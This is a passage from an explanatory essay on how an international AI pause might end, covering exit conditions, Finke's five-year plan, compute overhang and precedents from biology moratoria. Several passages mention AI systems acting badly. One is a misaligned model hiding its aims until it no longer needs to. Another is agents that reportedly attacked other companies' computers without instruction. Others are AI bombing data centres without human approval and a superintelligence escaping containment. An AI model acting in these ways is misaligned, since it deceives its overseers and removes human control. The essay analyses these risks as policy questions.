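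Wide access to permitted AI would help journalists, courts and opposition parties keep up with the government that monitors them. Plan A's open research would help spread that access. Wide access conflicts somewhat with safety, because criminals could use the same models and secret projects could use them for forbidden research. Governments could still keep a few dangerous abilities, such as help with designing biological weapons, out of public models. Letting the enforcers use a generally more capable model than everyone else would be harder to justify, because it would give them the advantage a pause is supposed to deny to any one group.

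## How a pause would end

If a pause lasted long enough for scientists to make progress, governments would have to decide when to lift it. They could lift it before the safety research had worked, or leave it in place for decades because nobody wanted to be blamed for ending it. Campaigners have written far more about starting a pause than about ending one. A commentary from the National University of Singapore made the same complaint about Anthropic's call for a slowdown, with the question "a pause toward what, exactly?"

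### Dates, tests, experts and votes

A date is the simplest exit condition because nobody can dispute whether it has arrived. But it doesn't depend on whether AI has become safer, and everyone can prepare for it. A 1930 naval treaty barred Britain, the United States and Japan from starting new battleships until the end of 1936. In 1934, Japan began designing battleships far above the agreed size limit, and Britain started building two on 1 January 1937. AI companies could likewise collect chips and data during a pause and start a training run on the first day it was legal.

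A technical test would tie the end of a pause to the reason for it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes several candidates. Developers might have to prove mathematically that a system meets safety requirements, explain all of a model's outputs using concepts they can identify inside it, or show that it withstands attack by well-paid testers. In one trial, testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system, and none of them got harmful output in all ten test cases. But when the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Withstanding attack would show only that outsiders could not misuse the model, which might still have dangerous aims of its own.

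Scientific consensus is harder to game. MIRI's draft treaty mentions an established consensus that alignment methods work, along with strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored AI project. Governments could appoint a council of experts to judge this, but they would have to agree on what to ask it. If they asked for the overall risk of catastrophe, governments that worried mostly about unemployment or were more cautious than the council might reject the answer. Finke suggests a list of narrower questions, like the lists of unsolved problems in mathematics. If lifting the pause required near-unanimity among scientists, a few dissenters could prolong it for years.

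Governments could also end the pause after a period without serious AI accidents. Such a period would be weak evidence of safety, because systems that cause no accidents under strict limits might cause them once the limits are lifted. Someone who wanted to prolong the pause could also cause an accident on purpose.

A vote would make politicians take responsibility for the decision, but the outcome could depend on what happened if they failed to agree. If the United States and China each had a veto, either could end a pause that expired unless both renewed it, or prolong one that continued until both agreed to lift it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

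### Finke's five-year plan

Finke reviewed the arrangements for ending eight sets of agreements. Six limit weapons: the Washington Naval Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the START treaties, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the newer treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. The other two protect the environment: the Paris Agreement on climate change, and the ozone agreements made in Vienna and Montreal. None of the eight lists conditions that would show it had achieved its purpose and could end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied member may leave.

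He judged possible conditions for relaxing a limit on training computation by four criteria. The first is accuracy, meaning that the condition reflects the real danger even when companies or campaigners try to manipulate it. The second is verifiability, meaning that everyone can tell whether the world has met the condition. The other two are how much freedom the condition leaves each government and whether earlier treaties have used something similar successfully.

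| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
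| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are Finke's own judgement, and a few look generous. For example, he rates the absence of incidents as highly verifiable, but also says it may be unclear whether an AI system or its user caused an incident. He thinks accuracy should count most if governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. That favours progress in safety, but nobody can yet say how much progress would be enough.

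He therefore recommends a five-year pause, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic disruption of society, and the member governments would have to accept them. If the governments could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Once they had agreed, they would raise the limit on computation in steps as the world met the conditions.

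The precedent is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which governments promised to study the ozone layer before they agreed to any limits. Finke would limit AI immediately and postpone only deciding the conditions for lifting the limits, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins.

This is a sensible way to begin when nobody knows enough to write the final test, but it leaves the hardest negotiation until the deadline. A government that wanted to race could then reject every proposal and wait for the agreement to end. The new organisation could reduce this problem by publishing draft conditions in its second year, when governments would still have three years to negotiate them.

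Finke would also let a member withdraw with four months' notice if, for instance, a country outside the agreement was catching up. The fastest anyone has completed a frontier data centre is roughly four months, so members would have time to respond if an outsider started building one. But a short notice period also helps a member that has secretly prepared to race. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

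### Who ends Plan A's last pause

Plan A would end its last pause when a technical condition is met, and it sets no fixed date. That pause begins in the mid-2030s, when AI models have reached the level of top human experts. According to *Introducing Plan A*, researchers first use these models, with safeguards in place, to develop models they can trust to do alignment research honestly. The trusted models then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they replace today's AI with a more mathematical kind that people can prove is aligned, or at least accepts correction.

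Around 2040, governments become certain enough of their AI to give it the final say over matters such as nuclear launches, while elected or appointed leaders keep control of ordinary policy. The decision to build superintelligence comes later and needs stronger proof, because a method that works on human-level AI may fail on something much more intelligent. This takes little time in the story, but Alexander says that is only for the sake of the narrative. He thinks that if the aligned AI wanted to wait until 2100, people should let it.

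Governments would decide when to trust the AI, and the AI would largely decide when to build superintelligence, so the second decision is only as safe as the first. Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, warns that a clever misaligned model could hide its aims until it no longer needed to. In *Plan A by AI 2040*, AI lie detectors become reliable in 2037, which would help a great deal if it happened. It is also unclear what the two governments would do if Washington were certain the AI could be trusted and Beijing were not.

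In Mowshowitz's survey of reactions, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that people working with AI on alignment would probably converge on wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion might be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that people would be unlikely to listen. He still thinks Plan A could produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full shutdown.

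In the comments on *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors concedes that AI may not become wise enough for the handover by default, and that making it so may be very difficult. He hopes that many people will make progress on this during the years they spend with human-level AI. Richard Ngo, who helped to critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover, and Mowshowitz reports that the authors would too. The plan could require independent teams in several countries to confirm that the AI is aligned, with each team using models it had trained itself. The teams could still all make the same mistake, but a single deceptive model would be less likely to fool them all.

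### What could build up in three years

A pause that ended all at once might release years of progress in a few months. Suppose governments freeze the capability of AI models for three years but let companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms. In Plan A, the world's compute grows about fivefold a year in the early 2030s. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the rate cited earlier, the overhang after three years is

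5³ × 3³ = 125 × 27 ≈ 3,400.

After a three-year pause, a company with the same share of the world's chips could train a model with effectively 3,400 times as much compute as before. That increase reflects all the progress in chips and algorithms that companies would otherwise have used during the pause. People would have had time to prepare, but they would then have to deal with three years of change at once.

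More chips would also speed up recursive self-improvement. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By his calculation, compute in Plan A grows about a hundredfold by 2033, so an explosion that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. By 2040 it might take a day.

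The table applies the same rule to several versions of a three-year pause. The research ban slows algorithmic progress to a factor of 1.3 a year, as in the earlier example. The last column includes only the effect of chips, so better algorithms could make the explosion even faster.

| During the pause | Growth in chips | Growth from algorithms | Total overhang | Length of an explosion that would have taken a year |
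|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips grow fivefold a year, research continues | 125 times | 27 times | 3,400 times | 13 days |
| Chips double each year, research continues | 8 times | 27 times | 216 times | 12 weeks |
| Chips grow fivefold a year, research ban | 125 times | 2.2 times | 275 times | 13 days |
| Number of chips stays the same, research continues | None | 27 times | 27 times | 1 year |
| Number of chips stays the same, research ban | None | 2.2 times | 2.2 times | 1 year |

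Fivefold growth is probably too high for most kinds of pause, because companies buy chips largely in the expectation of better models. In Plan A, however, an AI-driven boom keeps demand high. Doubling may be more realistic for an ordinary pause, but it would still leave a large overhang.

Limiting chip production makes the most difference. One commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A* would reduce the number of chip factories and ban research into more efficient chips, so that AI development would restart slowly if anyone left the deal. He thinks that if chips kept improving for several more decades, even a full shutdown could do more harm than good.

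Governments could also raise the training limit gradually. If they let effective compute grow fivefold a year, companies would need about five years to use up a 3,400-fold overhang, even if chips and algorithms stopped improving when the pause ended. This would prevent a sudden jump as long as everyone complied, but anyone who broke the limits could use the spare chips and methods at once. A cap on chips would help even if the agreement collapsed, because there would be fewer spare chips to use.

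Plan A proposes that each country destroy the other's new data centres if the deal fails. Davidson mainly doubts whether a government would go through with it. If the United States cheated, China would have to choose between racing and a response that led to the destruction of both countries' data centres. Preventing a quick recovery would also require destroying their chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of the economy. Fear of retaliation, which discourages an attack in a nuclear stand-off, would here discourage enforcement. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems might bomb a violator's data centres without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also remove the last chance for a person to notice a false alarm.

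Davidson leans towards first stopping growth in the number of chips and letting capability rise slowly through better algorithms. Governments could add chips later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they had already added. However, secret projects can steal algorithms more easily than chips, and some efficient new designs may make a model's reasoning harder for people to read. He is not sure which approach is safer.

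### Leicht's argument against starting again

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that development would probably resume from a worse position even if nobody stockpiled chips. He thinks the present situation is luckier than people realise. New methods have arrived about as early as the available chips allowed, so there is little overhang of computing power for them to exploit. Several private companies share the lead, which gives the public some protection against a single government or monopolist. Democracies also control most of the supply chain. If a pause broke up the industry, investors who had lost money might not return, and other countries would be quicker to seize the opportunity the second time.

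He argues that a pause in the United States would need support from people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, as well as from those who fear a catastrophe. He expects these groups to settle for a measure they all support and that can pass quickly, like the moratorium on building data centres that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Politicians facing an election would claim a victory and put off the treaty. Chips, money and researchers would then gather in a country that had not paused, beyond the reach of American voters.

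This is a good argument against an open-ended American moratorium. It is less convincing against an agreement that includes China and controls the supply of chips, because the industry would have fewer places to move. The advantages Leicht lists may also disappear without a pause. China is building its own chip industry, and a company that automated its research first could leave the others behind. The outcome of a pause should be compared with the position after several more years of racing, which could be worse than today's.

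Plan A's numbers give his argument some support. By Davidson's account, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, and China has also learned the American companies' methods. If the deal then failed and nobody destroyed the new data centres, the United States would restart with less than twice China's compute, down from ten times before the deal. If both countries destroyed them, the American advantage would return to about ten to one, but China would keep what it had learned. A cap on chips would preserve more of the American lead, so China might refuse it.

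Leicht prefers to start with transparency rules, then build up independent auditing, and later add narrow laws to fix the problems the auditors find. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what should happen if the auditors find that only a global pause would reduce the danger enough, which Leicht's three steps don't address. Governments that expected to need a pause only in an emergency would still have to plan in advance how to begin and end it.

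### Matthew Barnett's case against an indefinite pause

The opposite failure is a pause that nobody lifts. In the 2023 essay *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI for more than ten years, with no predictable end.

He describes three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright. They could extend a temporary pause, as Germany did after the Fukushima accident in 2011, when a three-month moratorium on nuclear power became part of a complete phase-out. Or they could keep AI legal but regulate it so strictly that nobody could build it. He compares this last possibility to nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

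Matthew Barnett thinks a pause would tend to continue by default. If developers had to prove that a model was safe, they would have to show that it wasn't hiding its intentions, and he doubts they could do this within decades, or perhaps even centuries. Overhang makes the problem worse, because lifting the pause becomes more frightening the longer it lasts. A government that let chips accumulate could therefore become too afraid to end the pause, and then lose control of how it ended.

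The benefits of waiting would shrink as researchers ran out of useful work, but the harms of delay would continue. About 620 million people would die during ten unnecessary years of delay, by Bostrom's figure. Superintelligence could not save all of them, but even a tenth of them would be 62 million people. People would also wait longer for relief from poverty and illness. Matthew Barnett notes that many economic models suggest AI could make people several orders of magnitude richer.

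A very long pause would also carry existential risk. Carlsmith's rough figure for the risk of catastrophe from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. Matthew Barnett considers it possible but unlikely that people would come to see a world without advanced AI as natural and never build it.

He was unsure whether a brief pause would do more good than harm. He thought an indefinite pause would probably require a global police state, but accepted that even this would be better than a clearly imminent AI catastrophe. His case against waiting rests partly on his 2023 view that arguments for such a catastrophe were abstract and had little support from the behaviour of real models. That point is weaker now that OpenAI's agents have attacked other companies' computers without being instructed to. His point about the burden of proof has held up better. A commenter on his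 essay replied that governments could allow particular kinds of AI as experts found them safe, without waiting for proof about all of them.

### Three moratoria in biology

Biologists and governments have ended earlier moratoria in different ways. In July 1974, a committee of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked researchers everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The committee feared that modified bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Researchers largely complied, although no law required them to.

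They used the next seven months to assess the hazards and plan precautions. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most experiments could resume under safeguards that matched their danger, such as using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The riskiest experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982, patients could buy human insulin made by modified bacteria.

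The American pause on gain-of-function research was less conclusive. In October 2014, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or contagious. This halted 21 projects, 10 of which officials later exempted. During the pause, consultants wrote an analysis of the risks and benefits that ran to about 1,000 pages, and an advisory board recommended extra review for the most worrying proposals.

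The government lifted the pause in December 2017, when it adopted a procedure for reviewing such proposals case by case. Scientists still disagreed about whether the research was worth the risk. By early 2019, officials had approved two influenza projects without publishing their reviews, and critics objected to the secrecy. In May 2025, Trump ordered a new halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. The new organisation in Finke's plan could likewise produce an orderly procedure without settling whether the work was safe.

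The bans on human cloning have lasted. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off too. Congress never passed a general ban, but California banned it for five years. During that time, a state committee studied the subject and recommended a lasting ban, which California adopted in 2002. Britain passed a ban in 2001, and dozens of other countries have similar laws. Nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys.

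California's law against human cloning is the clearest support for Matthew Barnett's worry that a temporary ban can become permanent. But few people wanted to clone humans, so there was little pressure to lift the ban. Many would expect enormous profits and military power from superintelligence, and patients might hope that it would save their lives. Because of that pressure, an AI pause seems more likely to end early than to last forever, at least in the first decade. This is uncertain, since Germany phased out nuclear power despite a large industry's efforts to prevent it.

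Of the three, the Asilomar scientists had the best way to end their pause, because they could sort experiments by danger and allow the safer ones first. Governments could similarly allow larger AI models for narrow tasks before larger general-purpose ones. But the biologists could contain their most dangerous experiments with sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria. AI researchers have no equivalent yet for a superintelligence, which might escape in ways its designers had never considered.
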